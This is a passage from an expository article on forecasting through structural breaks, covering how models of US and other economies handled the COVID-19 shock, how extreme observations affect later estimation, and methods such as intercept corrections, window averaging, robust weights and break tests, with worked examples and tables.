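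The unadjusted models were again more accurate for the longer recovery. US GDP passed its pre-pandemic level in the first half of 2021. With industrial production as the indicator, almost all the unadjusted models had predicted that this would happen during 2021, while the corrected forecasts suggested that it might not happen even by the end of 2022.

#### Other countries

The corrections were less reliable outside the United States. The table compares the median forecasts for GDP growth in 2020, all made with information from the end of April, with the International Monetary Fund's forecast from October, when most of the year was over.

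| Country | No adjustment | Intercept correction | Similarity estimation | IMF, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.8 | −4.3 | −1.1 | −4.3 |
| Germany | −3.1 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −6.0 |
| France | −8.5 | −2.7 | 1.4 | −9.8 |
| Italy | −7.8 | −4.5 | −18.9 | −10.6 |
| United Kingdom | −0.4 | −6.2 | 1.1 | −9.8 |
| Japan | 0.5 | −9.9 | −0.5 | −5.3 |
| Canada | −0.2 | −3.7 | −0.6 | −7.1 |

The intercept correction moved the forecast towards the IMF's for five countries and away from it for France and Italy. Industrial production had fallen in March by 18 percent in France and 33 percent in Italy, so the unadjusted models already predicted a deep recession in both. A correction can easily make a forecast worse when the model's indicators already reflect most of the shock.

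In their July version, Foroni and colleagues link the extreme similarity forecast for Italy to the country's troubled recovery after the financial crisis. The model was estimated only on those years, so the forecast projected that whole experience forward. The same version contains the annual forecasts in the table. Its manuscript is dated July 17, about two weeks before the first US estimate for the second quarter, so these US forecasts, unlike the first-quarter nowcasts, were made before the worst of the collapse appeared in the GDP figures. Foroni and colleagues again favour the intercept correction in the abstract of the journal article, published in 2022.

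### Building a pandemic shock from past shocks

By June, forecasters could measure the first effects of the closures. Primiceri and Tambalotti (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting in the Time of COVID-19*, had monthly data up to April and wanted to predict what would follow. They used a vector autoregression (VAR), a model in which each series depends on past values of every series. They estimated it on six US series, including employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, from December 1988 to February 2020.

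They made three assumptions:

1. The pandemic caused all the unexpected movement in March and April.
2. Its effects would spread through the economy like those of the mixture of past shocks that would have produced the same forecast errors.
3. The forecaster chooses the future path of the pandemic, because the economic data contain no information about it.

They illustrate the second assumption with round numbers. Suppose a typical fall in demand raises unemployment by 5 and lowers inflation by 1, while a typical supply shock raises both by 1. If unemployment has risen by 11 and inflation has fallen by 1, a fall in demand twice the typical size and one typical supply shock together match the data exactly. The forecaster can then use the past effects of those two shocks to predict the coming months.

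On its own, this would have predicted "a Great Depression, or worse", because the effects of past shocks tended to build up for months. Primiceri and Tambalotti therefore adjusted the forecast for how fast the pandemic might fade. Let $s_j$ be its severity $j$ months after March, relative to April. They assumed that ordinary shocks keep about 90 percent of their force from one month to the next, so the extra push in month $j$ is proportional to

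$$s_j-0.9\,s_{j-1}.$$

In the baseline scenario, severity falls from 1 to 0.97 in May, so the extra push is 0.07, which deepens the recession. In the optimistic scenario, severity falls to 0.9 in May and 0.6 in June, so the extra push is zero and then −0.21, which starts the recovery. A third scenario adds a second wave that peaks in February 2021. The 90 percent figure comes from an estimated model of ordinary business cycles, so applying it to the pandemic is another assumption.

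#### How the forecasts turned out

Primiceri and Tambalotti's baseline forecast predicted that unemployment would rise above 20 percent and return to 5 percent only at the start of 2023. Instead, it fell from 14.7 percent in April to 6.7 percent in December. They also predicted that consumption would fall by about 24 percent (not annualised) in the second quarter, but it fell by about 10 percent. They published these forecasts in June, when most of the period from April to December was still ahead.

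The optimistic scenario had unemployment peaking near 15 percent, which was close to the actual peak. Its annualised consumption growth of 41 percent in the third quarter was almost exactly right, but it started from a level that was much too low.

Ho points out that the baseline's assumption that the pandemic would be nearly over by January 2021 was too optimistic. The economy recovered much faster than forecast even though the pandemic lasted longer, so a perfect forecast of infections would not have solved the problem. The main error was in the link between the pandemic and the economy.

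Economists already knew that many workers had lost their jobs only temporarily. Ho argues that forecasters could have used this knowledge to make the model's assumptions less rigid. A rough calculation shows how much persistence matters. Unemployment in April was about 11 percentage points above its February level. If 95 percent of that excess had remained from each month to the next, it would have been 7.4 points in December, compared with 1.9 points if 80 percent had remained. The actual excess in December was 3.2 points, which implies that about 86 percent remained each month.

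A forecaster who considered the two rates equally likely would have predicted an excess of about 4.7 points, with a range wide enough to include the outcome. Ho recommends treating the old coefficients as probably close, but not identical, to the new ones and updating them with new data. The 95 percent ranges of Primiceri and Tambalotti left out the rapid rebound in unemployment and consumption because their model did not allow persistence to change.

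Adding more data did not fix this. When Primiceri and Tambalotti included the number of workers on temporary layoff, the projections hardly changed. The VAR could only use the relation between temporary layoffs and the economy in earlier recessions, when such layoffs were less common.

### Adjustments from outside the model

Some forecasters estimated the size of the shock directly from the closures. SUERF's *How deep will it fall* reports an IMF official's view that closing nonessential services would affect about a third of output. Each month of closure would then cut annual GDP by one third of one twelfth, or nearly 3 percent, before any knock-on effects.

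This calculation needs no post-break data or similar past crisis for comparison, but the forecaster has to guess how long the closures will last. Before the pandemic, the ECB's panel of professional forecasters expected euro-area GDP to grow by 1.1 percent in 2020. It fell by 6 to 7 percent, and the shortfall of 7 to 8 points corresponds to a little under three months of closure. The method therefore gave the right order of magnitude, though real closures varied in length and were never complete.

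The same panel cut its forecast for 2020 to −5.5 percent in May, as investingLive's *ECB releases the results of its latest survey of professional forecasters* reported, and to −8.3 percent in July. The May forecast was closer. New data had shown a deeper collapse in spring but little about the summer rebound.

Kaufmann (2020), in *COVID-19 outbreak and beyond*, forecast Swiss GDP using another early measure, the number of workers on short-time work from January to April. In these schemes, employees work fewer hours and the state replaces part of their pay. The model predicted that GDP would fall by 5.7 percent over two quarters, with a lasting loss of 4 percent. According to the model, GDP was unlikely to return to its pre-crisis level in 2021, but it passed that level during the year. As with the US models, early data helped forecast the collapse, but relying on past recessions made the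 predicted recovery too slow.

Economists at the ECB (2020) adjusted their short-term models in three ways for the second and third quarters. They added weekly card payments, allowed GDP to respond nonlinearly to a survey of purchasing managers, and used the tails of a forecast distribution instead of its centre. The survey index lies between 0 and 100 because it measures how widespread a change is among firms, not how large it is. If nearly every firm reports lower output, the index is about the same whether output fell by 5 percent or 50 percent.

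For the tail forecasts, the economists used the 5th percentile of the distribution for the second quarter and the 99th percentile for the third. They made the estimates in real time, but they chose the tails based on their own judgement that a collapse and then a sharp rebound were likely. The model could estimate the size of an extreme outcome only after they had chosen its direction.

More flexible models also struggle with unprecedented data. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* tests machine-learning methods on a large set of UK series and finds nonlinear methods the most promising, but warns that some of them cannot extrapolate. A regression tree, for instance, sorts past periods into groups and forecasts the average outcome of the matching group. If output has never fallen by more than 2 percent in a quarter, the tree cannot forecast a fall of 9 percent. Adding a linear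 part to the model removes this limit, but the forecaster then has to assume that the linear relationship holds beyond the range of past data.

### Extreme observations in later estimation

The spring figures created a new problem, because a few observations that extreme can dominate a regression on decades of data. US payroll employment, for example, fell by about 15 percent in April 2020, nearly 16 times the previous one-month record, according to Carriero, Clark, Marcellino and Mertens.

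Take an autoregression with a slope of 0.5, a mean of zero and 375 ordinary months in which the series has a variance of 1. Now add one month in which the series rebounds from −50 to 10. The least-squares slope becomes

$$\frac{375(0.5)+(-50)(10)}{375+50^2}\approx-0.11.$$

One pair of observations has changed the sign of the slope. The forecaster can leave the pair out, which restores the slope to 0.5, or keep it and give it less weight.

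Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, chose the second option. They multiply the standard deviation of every shock by a factor $s_t$, which equals 1 before March 2020. They estimate separate factors for March, April and May, then let the factor decline gradually towards 1. Estimation then divides each squared error by $s_t^2$. In the example, a factor of 35 for the rebound month gives that month a weight of 1/1,225 and results in a slope of about 0.496.

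In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song find that leaving out a few extreme months is a promising and simpler alternative to modelling the outliers. When evaluated in real time, the VAR forecast poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but its later forecasts were about as accurate as those of the professional panel. An early version of the paper had given a pessimistic outlook because the estimated model treated the fall in activity as long-lasting.

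The two options give similar coefficient estimates. Lenza and Primiceri accept that leaving out the observations may be good enough for this purpose, but warn that it "vastly underestimates uncertainty" in forecasts. Without the extreme months, forecasts are based on the assumption that the next shock will be an ordinary one, but a forecaster in June 2020 had good reason to expect more large shocks.

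Their comparison of forecasts from June 2020 supports this. With a constant variance, later outcomes lay outside the 95 percent range or at its edge. With the larger variance, the range was much wider. By September, the choice of variance made little difference because volatility had fallen. But this was not a real-time test, because the forecasts for employment, consumption and prices used the actual unemployment rate up to September and professional forecasts of it after that.

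Ho notes that the point forecasts hardly changed, because the method keeps the coefficients close to their old values. When given the path of unemployment, the model forecast employment, consumption and prices reasonably well. Without that information, it would probably have missed the rapid fall in unemployment. The method also assumes that the variance of every shock rises by the same proportion. This is doubtful, because Carriero and colleagues report that real income rose by about 12 percent in the month employment collapsed.

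#### How long high volatility lasts

The width of forecast ranges after a large shock depends on how long the forecaster expects volatility to stay high. Suppose monthly shocks normally have a standard deviation of 1 and the latest shock was 15. If volatility follows a random walk and has risen to 15, next month's 95 percent range is about ±29. If the shock was a one-off jump, with a 2 percent chance of another each month, the range is about ±2.2.

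Carriero and colleagues' model allows for both lasting changes in volatility and one-off outliers. Ho reports that allowing for outliers narrowed the forecast ranges and arguably made them more reasonable. The best choice depends on the date. In April 2020, more extreme months were likely, so a model built on a quick return to normal would have given false confidence. By autumn, a model that still built in shocks as large as April's would have given ranges too wide to be useful.

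### Inflation from 2021 to 2023

An adjustment that worked for output in 2020 would not necessarily have worked for inflation afterwards. In Primiceri and Tambalotti's baseline, core inflation, which excludes food and energy, turned negative and then returned to 2 percent in mid-2021. Actual core inflation was well above 3 percent by then, and above 5 percent in early 2022.

A longer sample would have made this forecast worse. Primiceri and Tambalotti started their main sample in 1988 because inflation had responded little to recessions since then. When they started it in 1959 instead, the model predicted deeper deflation, lasting through 2023. In both samples, the past relation between high unemployment and low inflation pushed the forecast in the wrong direction.

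Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 2020, the ECB's panel expected euro-area inflation of 1.0 percent in 2021 and 1.3 percent in 2022. Actual inflation was 2.6 and 8.4 percent. Part of the error came from events that nobody could have included in a pandemic adjustment, such as the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Adjusting for volatility offered only limited protection. If a model's variance had returned to normal by late 2020, its forecast ranges for the next two years would have been narrow again, just before inflation made its largest move in decades. A forecaster who expected more large shocks could have kept the ranges wide, but would still have needed a separate reason to raise the inflation forecast itself.

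## Updating the forecast as post-break observations arrive

The first post-break outcome gives the forecaster a direct but noisy measurement of the shift. In the mean-shift example, if there are enough old data to know the old mean almost exactly, the first post-break forecast error is $\delta$ plus one period's noise. The simplest automated intercept correction adds this whole error to the next forecast.

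### Correcting a forecast with one error

If the shift lasts, the correction removes $\delta$ from the next forecast error but adds the noise from the first one. The next error is then the difference between two independent noise terms, so its expected square is $2\sigma^2$, compared with $\delta^2+\sigma^2$ without the correction. The correction therefore helps if the shift is larger than $\sigma$.

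If the shock was temporary and the series has returned to its old mean, the uncorrected forecast has an MSFE of only $\sigma^2$, and the correction raises it to $\delta^2+2\sigma^2$. In units of $\sigma^2$:

| Size of shock | Lasting, no correction | Lasting, corrected | Temporary, no correction | Temporary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma/2$ | 1.25 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| $\sigma$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
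| $2\sigma$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| $3\sigma$ | 10 | 2 | 1 | 11 |

In a 1996 article, Michael Clements and David Hendry analysed intercept corrections as a response to structural change. They argued for accepting the higher variance these corrections bring in return for lower bias.

If the shock lasts with probability $p$, the full correction lowers the MSFE on average only if $(2p-1)\delta^2>\sigma^2$. For a shock of $2\sigma$, $p$ must exceed 62.5 percent. For a shock of $\sigma$ or less, the full correction does not lower the MSFE on average for any $p$.

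A partial correction is safer. The best fraction of the error to carry forward is

$$\frac{p\,\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For a shock of $3\sigma$ that is equally likely to be lasting or temporary, the best share of the error to carry forward is 45 percent. This lowers the MSFE from 5.5 with no correction to about 3.5, whereas carrying forward the whole error would raise it to 6.5. The forecaster has to guess $p$ and $\delta$, but even rough guesses can show that a full correction is too large.

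A forecaster can usually tell from the second outcome whether a large shock was temporary. After a shock of $3\sigma$, the rule of calling it lasting if the second error exceeds $1.5\sigma$ will be wrong 7 percent of the time. With a shock of $\sigma$ and a cutoff of $\sigma/2$, the rule will be wrong 31 percent of the time.

Intercept corrections work less well if a slope has changed. Suppose the slope in a predictive regression changes by $\Delta b$, and the predictor has mean zero, variance $\sigma_x^2$ and a correlation of $r$ with its own previous value. The latest error reflects the previous value of the predictor, but the next forecast depends on the current one. Carrying the error forward lowers the MSFE only if

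$$(\Delta b)^2\sigma_x^2(2r-1)>\sigma^2.$$

If $r$ is below one half, the correction always raises the MSFE. Even with $r=0.9$ and both variances equal to 1, the correction lowers the MSFE only if the slope changes by more than 1.1.

### Differenced and smoothed forecasts

In a first-order autoregression, adding the latest error to the forecast gives

$$(c+\phi\,y_T)+(y_T-c-\phi\,y_{T-1})=y_T+\phi\,(y_T-y_{T-1}).$$

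The forecast no longer contains the intercept $c$, so a wrong intercept doesn't bias it. Forecasters call this a differenced forecast because it predicts the next change from the latest change. With $\phi=0$, it is the no-change forecast of a random walk.

In the earlier autoregression with a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the differenced forecast has an MSFE of 2 once there is one post-break observation, however far the intercept has moved. The old model's MSFE is 5 if the intercept rose by 2. If there was no break, the old model's MSFE is 1, and switching to the differenced forecast doubles it.

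*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports a similar pattern for random-walk forecasts. They raise the MSFE if there is no break or if the break comes after the forecast origin, but lower it if the break has already happened by then.

Smoothing reduces the noise by averaging several recent errors. Castle and colleagues link their analysis to the smoothed robust forecasts that Andrew Martinez, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry proposed in 2022. The next table shows how a simple average changes the MSFE in the mean-shift example, where the lasting shift is $2\sigma$ and the MSFE without correction is 5.

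| Post-break observations | Latest error | Average of last four errors | Average of post-break errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The four-period average adapts more slowly because it still includes errors from before the break. From the third observation on, it is better than using only the latest error. The method in the last column is at least as good throughout, but it requires knowing the break date.

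### Forecasts several periods ahead

Guillaume Chevillon (2016) studied multi-period forecasts after location shifts, including how intercept corrections interact with the choice between iterated and direct forecasts. An iterated forecast applies a one-period model repeatedly, while a direct forecast uses a model fitted to outcomes several periods ahead.

The form of the correction matters. In the autoregression with a slope of 0.5, if the intercept rises by 2, the old model's four-period-ahead forecast is too low by 3.75 on average, because the effect accumulates to $2(1+0.5+0.25+0.125)$.

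One option is to add the latest one-period error at each of the four steps. This removes the bias but multiplies the noise in that error by 1.875. The other is to add the latest four-period error, which is the newest outcome minus the forecast made of it four periods earlier. This error contains less noise but reflects the whole shift only after four post-break observations.

| Correction to the four-period forecast | MSFE after one observation | MSFE after four observations |
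|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Latest one-period error, added at each step | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Latest four-period error | 5.7 | 2.7 |

A mistaken correction also adds more forecast error at longer horizons. If the shock of 2 was a one-period disturbance, adding it at each step would raise the four-period MSFE from 1.3 to 18.9. In a more persistent series, with a slope of 0.9, the same correction would multiply the noise in the error by 3.4 instead of 1.9.

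### How much old data to keep

With several post-break observations, the forecaster can estimate the new mean directly. The question is then whether the old observations are still worth using. With $n$ observations before the break and $m$ after it, the formulas from the first section show that post-break data alone give a lower MSFE than the full sample only if

$$|\delta|>\sigma\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n}.$$

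The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two sample means. For $n=100$, it is about $\sigma$ with one post-break observation, $0.46\sigma$ with five and $0.22\sigma$ with 25. A break that is too small to act on at first can therefore become worth acting on as post-break observations accumulate.

The forecaster doesn't have to choose between the two samples. Suppose the forecast gives weight $k$ to the old mean and $1-k$ to the post-break average. Its estimation error has an expected square of

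$$k^2\Big(\delta^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)+(1-k)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m},$$

and the best weight on the old mean is

$$k=\frac{\sigma^2/m}{\sigma^2/m+\sigma^2/n+\delta^2}.$$

With $n=100$, $m=5$ and $\delta=0.3\sigma$, the best forecast puts two thirds of the weight on a mean that is known to be out of date:

| Forecast | Estimation error, in units of $\sigma^2$ | MSFE, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
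| Post-break data only | 0.200 | 1.200 |
| Full sample | 0.091 | 1.091 |
| Best mix | 0.067 | 1.067 |

The mix reduces the estimation error by 27 percent compared with the full sample but lowers the MSFE by only 2 percent, because most of the MSFE comes from noise.

Pesaran and colleagues derive the same solution in the form of weights on individual observations. With a single break, all observations in the same regime get equal weight. Here, each new observation gets ten times the weight of an old one, but there are twenty times as many old observations, so together they get twice the weight of the new ones.

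If the noise variance also changes, each regime's own variance replaces $\sigma^2$ in its part of the formula. In the same example, quadrupling the variance after the break raises the best weight on the old mean from 67 to 89 percent, because the new observations are less informative. Pesaran and Timmermann find that old data are most useful when the break is small, the post-break sample is short and the noise variance has risen.

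With more than one break, the latest regime doesn't always get the highest weight. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations in which the mean was half a standard deviation below its current level for the first 30 periods and 1.5 standard deviations above it for the next 30. The oldest observations get the most weight because their bias offsets that of the middle ones. Choosing these weights requires knowing the size of both shifts, and if the estimates are wrong, the biases may no longer cancel.

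#### Using an earlier adjustment

The best mix pulls the estimate towards the pre-break mean. A forecaster who has already used donors to adjust the forecast can pull the estimate towards that adjusted forecast instead.

Suppose the donor estimate of a lasting shift is 2 with an error variance of 1, the noise variance is also 1, and the first post-break forecast error is 4. The donor estimate and the new forecast error are equally precise, so the best estimate of the shift is their average, 3. If the donor estimate is unbiased, the next forecast has an MSFE of 1.5, compared with 2 for a correction based only on the first forecast error. After nine post-break observations, the donor estimate should get 10 percent of the weight.

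If the donors were misleading, the new data will gradually correct the forecast. But if the forecaster sets the error variance of the donor estimate too low, the forecast will stay near the wrong value for too long.

### When the date and size of the break are unknown

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate $\delta$ and often the break date. Large errors in these estimates can cancel the benefit of the best mix.

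#### Choosing an estimation window

Pesaran and Timmermann propose five methods:

1. Estimate the break date and use only the observations after it.
2. Estimate the size of the break as well, and add old observations as long as the reduction in variance outweighs the estimated increase in squared bias.
3. Try windows with different starting dates and choose among them by cross-validation on the most recent outcomes.
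4. Average the forecasts from all these windows, giving more weight to those with a lower recent MSFE.
5. Average them with equal weights.

The last three methods don't require an estimate of the break date, although the forecaster can use one to limit the windows considered.

In simulated samples of 100 to 200 observations, the best method depended on the break. After a large change in the coefficients, estimating the break date first improved the forecasts. After a small change in the predictor's slope, averaging without an estimated date did better. If only the noise variance changed, using the full sample was generally best. With no break, cross-validation and equal-weight averaging raised the MSFE by only 2 or 3 percent.

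The second method comes closest to the theory but generally did slightly worse than using only the observations after the estimated break. It needs estimates of the break's date and size, and their errors compound. When a large break came 75 observations into a sample of 100, the estimated date was observation 62 on average.

Soon after a break, cross-validation is biased towards long windows, because most of the forecasts used to choose the window are for pre-break outcomes. Pesaran and Timmermann reserve the last quarter of the sample for judging the windows, which gives 25 forecasts in a sample of 100. If the break happened five periods ago, 20 of those are for outcomes before the break.

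#### Averaging over windows

Averaging forecasts from different windows gives recent observations more weight because they appear in more of the windows. With windows of 10, 50 and 100 observations, each of the latest ten observations gets a weight of 4.3 percent, each of the next 40 gets 1 percent, and each of the oldest 50 gets 0.3 percent.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, show that after a shift in the mean, averaging forecasts from different estimation windows gives a smaller bias than forecasting from the full sample. Averaging requires no information about the break. With 100 observations, it lowers the mean squared forecast error by about 10 percent if the mean moved by $\sigma$ just before the last five, and raises it by about 1 percent if there was no break.

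In their simulations, averaging also did better than using only the data after an estimated break date when the shift was $0.75\sigma$ or smaller, but worse when it was $1\sigma$.

Pesaran and Pick also forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures. Averaging over windows had the lowest root MSFE on average, but many of the differences from other methods were not statistically significant.

#### Weights that allow for any break date

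Pesaran and colleagues average over possible break dates instead. In a large sample, if the date were known, the best forecast would put almost all the weight on the post-break observations. Treating every date as equally likely and averaging the resulting weights gives observation $t$ a weight of approximately

$$w_t=\frac{-\ln(1-t/T)}{T-1}, \qquad t<T,$$

and the last observation a weight of $\ln T/(T-1)$. The forecaster then rescales the weights to sum to one. With 100 observations, the latest gets 4.5 percent of the weight, the one in the middle 0.7 percent and the first almost nothing.

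These robust weights need no estimate of the size of the break. In a large sample, uncertainty about the size affects the weights less than uncertainty about the date. If the forecaster knows roughly when the break happened, averaging over that shorter range of possible dates gives more weight to the data after the break.

#### Discounting old data

Exponential smoothing multiplies the weight of each observation by a factor $\gamma$ below one for every period that passes. With a long record and no predictors, the forecast follows a simple rule:

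$$\text{new forecast}=\text{old forecast}+(1-\gamma)\times\text{latest error}.$$

This is a partial intercept correction applied in every period. With $\gamma=0$, it carries forward the whole error.

With $\gamma=0.95$, the forecast still has 77 percent of its initial bias after five post-break observations, and noise in past data adds 2.6 percent of $\sigma^2$ to the MSFE. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.8 reduces the remaining bias to 33 percent but raises the noise contribution to 11 percent of $\sigma^2$.

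Discounting works better for gradual drift than for abrupt breaks. Pesaran and colleagues show that exponential weights are close to optimal in a long sample if the mean follows a random walk. If the standard deviation of each step in the mean is 5 percent of the noise's standard deviation, the best $\gamma$ is about 0.95.

#### The cost of estimating the break

Pesaran and colleagues compared these methods in the mean-shift model with 95 observations before the break and five after it. The table gives each method's MSFE relative to a forecast that weights all 100 observations equally.

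| Method | $\delta=\sigma/2$ | $\delta=\sigma$ | $\delta=2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, break known | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Post-break data only, date known | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Best weights, break estimated | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Post-break data only, date estimated | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Robust weights, break in last quarter of sample | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Robust weights, any date | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
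| Average over windows | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Exponential smoothing, estimated $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

When the shift was $\sigma/2$, estimating the break turned a possible 10 percent gain into a 2 percent loss. When the shift was $2\sigma$, the estimates were good enough to keep most of the gain, and the robust weights left too much bias in the forecast.

For shifts of both $\sigma/2$ and $\sigma$, using only the knowledge that the break was in the last quarter of the sample gave the lowest MSFE of any method that didn't use the exact date. A forecaster who knows when a law took effect or a crisis began can often date the break more precisely than that.

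### Combining the full sample with post-break data

The best mix of old and new data can also be written as a combination of the full-sample and post-break forecasts. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, show that the best weight on the full-sample forecast is

$$\frac{1}{1+\zeta}, \qquad \zeta=\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2(1/m+1/n)}$$

in the mean-shift example. The shift is at its break-even size when $\zeta=1$, and the two forecasts then get equal weight. For the earlier shift of $0.3\sigma$, $\zeta$ is 0.43, so the full-sample forecast gets 70 percent of the weight.

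The forecaster doesn't know $\zeta$ but can replace it with the Wald statistic for the break. That statistic averages $\zeta+1$, so it tends to give the post-break forecast too much weight. The next table shows how much error this adds when the break date is known. It includes only the error that depends on the choice of method, scaled so that using post-break data alone gives 1.

| Shift relative to break-even size | Full sample | Post-break data only | Mix, $\zeta$ known | Mix, $\zeta$ estimated |
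|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.18 |

With an estimated weight, the mix avoids the worst errors of either forecast, but it isn't the best choice for every size of shift.

Tae-Hwy Lee, Shahnaz Parsaeian and Aman Ullah developed another combined estimator, which weights the full-sample estimate according to the severity of the break. In the University of Kansas' *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (2022), Parsaeian says that using it has "no cost" and that at worst it performs as well as the post-break estimator.

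That guarantee cannot hold in every model. When only a mean changes and the noise is normal, any other estimator will do worse than the post-break average for some shift sizes, as the last row of the table illustrates. The guarantee is also only a comparison with using post-break data alone. After a small break, using the full sample may be better than either approach.

Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, combine forecasts only after a monitoring procedure signals a change. This avoids giving extra weight to recent data in stable periods, but the combination can't improve the forecast until the procedure detects the break.

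### Testing whether to model the break

Boot and Pick also developed a test that directly compares the full-sample and post-break forecasts. Its null hypothesis is that they have the same MSFE, so it rejects only if there is strong evidence that modelling the break will help.

If the date is known, the null hypothesis is $\zeta=1$. The forecaster computes the usual Wald statistic but compares it with a 5 percent critical value of 7.00 instead of 3.84.

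In a regression, the test measures only how the break changes the forecast at the predictor's current value. Suppose the intercept rises from 1 to 2 and the slope falls from 0.5 to 0. If the predictor is 2, the old and new equations both predict 2, so the break affects the forecast only if the predictor moves.

If the break date is unknown, the break has to be larger before modelling it improves the forecast, because the estimated post-break sample may start too early or too late. The test then searches over possible dates, like the sup-F test. Boot and Pick's large-sample results imply the following values for a mean shift in 200 observations.

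| Observations before and after | Break-even shift, date known | Break-even shift, date estimated | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 170 | $0.20\sigma$ | $0.59\sigma$ | 23.7 |
| 100 and 100 | $0.14\sigma$ | $0.28\sigma$ | 16.7 |
| 170 and 30 | $0.20\sigma$ | $0.23\sigma$ | 11.4 |

Andrews's original critical value for the sup-F test was 8.85 at every date. The break-even shift is largest for an early break because the search leaves out dates near the start of the sample, so the estimated date tends to be too late and the forecaster discards useful post-break data. For a late break, the estimated date tends to be too early, which adds some old observations and lowers the variance.

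The main version of the test does not cover breaks in the last 15 percent of the sample. With 120 monthly observations, it can be used only once there are about 18 post-break observations, so it cannot help forecasters decide how to respond to the first few.

### Gains on real data

Pesaran and colleagues tested the methods by using the yield curve to forecast GDP growth in nine countries for 1994 to 2009. The table shows how much each method changed the MSFE, on average across the countries, compared with weighting all past data equally.

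| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Robust weights, any date | −8.5% | −0.7% |
| Best weights, breaks estimated | −2.6% | +6.9% |
| Average over windows | −0.9% | 0.0% |
| Data after the last estimated break | +19.1% | +7.4% |
| Discounting, same rate for every country | −7.6% | +102% |
| Discounting, separate rate for each country | +339% | +51% |

Robust weights gave the largest gain one quarter ahead, and that gain was statistically significant. The gain almost disappeared four quarters ahead. From 2001 to 2006, these weights raised the four-quarter mean squared forecast error by about 10 percent. Discarding all data from before the last estimated break made forecasts worse at both horizons.

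When older observations are discounted, forecast accuracy depends heavily on the discount rate. Pesaran and colleagues chose each country's rate by how well forecasts using it had performed in the ten years before 1994. Averaging the rates across countries removed most of the resulting loss of accuracy in forecasts one quarter ahead, but not four quarters ahead.

Boot and Pick tested their method on 130 monthly US series, with forecasts from 1970 to 2015. They made each forecast with an autoregression estimated on the previous 120 months, allowing for a break in the intercept. For models with one lag, Andrews's test found a break in 22 percent of the estimation samples, while their own test found one worth modelling in only 10 percent. With six lags, the figures were 11 and 4 percent.

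Using the new test instead of Andrews's to decide whether to drop pre-break data lowered the mean squared forecast error by 5.2 percent with one lag and 7.1 percent with six. The gains were largest for interest and exchange rates, at 12 and 15 percent. Combining the post-break and full-sample forecasts after a rejection gave similar results.

These averages include only the samples in which at least one of the tests found a break, so the gain across all forecasts is smaller. The baseline is a forecaster who follows Andrews's test, not one who always uses the whole window, so much of the gain may come from ignoring breaks too small to model. These figures alone don't show that modelling the remaining breaks improved forecasts.

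Another way to respond to a detected break is to keep the full sample and change the model. Castle and colleagues do this in two stages in their 2024 article. They first search for level shifts, using a strict significance level so that they detect mainly large ones. They then multiply each detected shift by the series' previous value, which allows the slope to change on the same date, and keep only the terms that the data support.

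In the simulations described earlier, this second stage improved forecasts a lot after slope changes but made them slightly worse when only the intercept had changed. It also needs enough post-break observations to distinguish the two kinds of change.
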